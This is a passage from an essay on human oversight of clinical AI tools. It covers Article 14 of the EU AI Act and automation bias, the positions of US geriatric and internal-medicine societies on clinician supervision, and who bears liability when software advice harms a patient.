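Article 14 is the only one of the three provisions that mentions automation bias. It requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include AI in medical devices that an outside body must approve before sale. A separate article requires hospitals and other users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

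The requirement for authority is valuable because a hospital that punished staff for departing from the software's estimates would have trouble meeting it. The requirement for awareness of automation bias is less valuable, because earlier research found that instructions and training don't prevent the bias. Article 14 also sets no minimum time for a review and no share of errors that an overseer must catch. A hospital could probably satisfy much of the article with a training course and an override button, without testing whether its surgeons notice a bad discharge plan.

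### Should clinicians supervise AI at all?

In its February 2026 comments to the US health department, *AGS Comments on HHS RFI on Accelerating Adoption and Use of AI*, the American Geriatrics Society asked for a focus on clinician-in-the-loop AI for decisions in geriatrics, developed jointly by computer scientists and geriatrics professionals. It also wanted researchers to test models independently in different health systems and among people who have cognitive impairment, have limited function or live in rural areas. It asked for older people and their carers to help design and evaluate the tools.

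Bharija and colleagues wrote the society's July position statement on generative AI, including systems that can start clinical or administrative actions themselves. They list errors of omission and over-reliance among the risks. They argue that these risks may be greater for older people because training data may contain too little about tasks such as deprescribing, discussing goals of care and obtaining consent from someone whose mental capacity is in doubt. They therefore call for validation in older patients, monitoring after a system enters use and clinician oversight.

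In its 2024 statement, *Recommendations for Clinicians, Technologists, and Healthcare Organizations*, the Society of General Internal Medicine, which represents American general physicians, urges developers to stop expecting clinicians to "supervise" generative AI and instead to hold their products to the same high standards that apply to clinical staff. The Society still wants clinicians to critically appraise the evidence for a tool before they bring it into their practice.

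Both societies want well-tested tools, and neither wants AI to replace clinicians. They differ over how much of the safety case should rest on clinicians noticing mistakes. The internists have the better argument about developers. If a company knows that its software sometimes advises stopping a sedative abruptly, it can correct that once for everyone. If it only warns users to "check all outputs", thousands of busy doctors must each catch the same mistake.

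But the geriatricians are right that someone must still look at the patient. A sensible division of work would make developers responsible for errors they can find by testing, and ask clinicians to supply what is missing from the record. It would also have to give clinicians time to talk to the patient.

### Who is liable?

None of these rules settles who pays compensation when advice harms a patient. In its comments, the American Geriatrics Society asks for work on legal frameworks that "define liability boundaries" for software that isn't a medical device, which suggests the society considers those boundaries unclear. General practitioners raised the same worry in the interviews and surveys.

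Courts usually start with ordinary negligence and ask what a reasonably competent clinician would have done. Suppose the surgeon follows the software's advice to stop Mrs Doyle's anticoagulant and she has a stroke. If a competent surgeon would have opened the scanned letter about her earlier stroke, the software's advice is a weak defence. If the letter was filed where no reasonable doctor would have looked, his defence is much stronger, and attention may turn to the hospital's records system.

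Overriding an AI's advice also carries a legal risk. If a surgeon dismisses a correct warning about a patient's sleeping tablet and she falls, the record may show that he saw the warning and rejected it. He could defend himself if he had written down that she understood the risk and wanted to keep taking the tablet, but without a recorded reason, the warning would be evidence against him.

This may push doctors towards following the software. Overriding it often leaves a record that a lawyer can find, while accepting its recommendation looks like normal practice. The pressure would grow if most hospitals used the same system and its advice became the accepted standard of care. It is still uncertain how far courts will go in treating such advice as the standard.

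The hospital may be liable as the surgeon's employer, or for its own failings, such as buying a tool that nobody had tested on frail patients. The law on claims against developers is less settled in the United States, where courts have not always treated software as a product. The European Union's new product liability directive expressly covers software, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026 to products that reach the market after that date.

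A developer can also argue that the clinician made the final decision. A human in the loop then protects the company even if that person had no realistic chance of noticing the error. UnitedHealth's defence similarly depends on the claim that its medical directors made the decisions themselves. In either case, a court would need to know what the reviewer could see, how long the review took, and what happened to reviewers who disagreed with the software. Keeping those records from the start would help a hospital defend a surgeon who had checked properly, but would also make it harder for the hospital to blame one who never had the chance.
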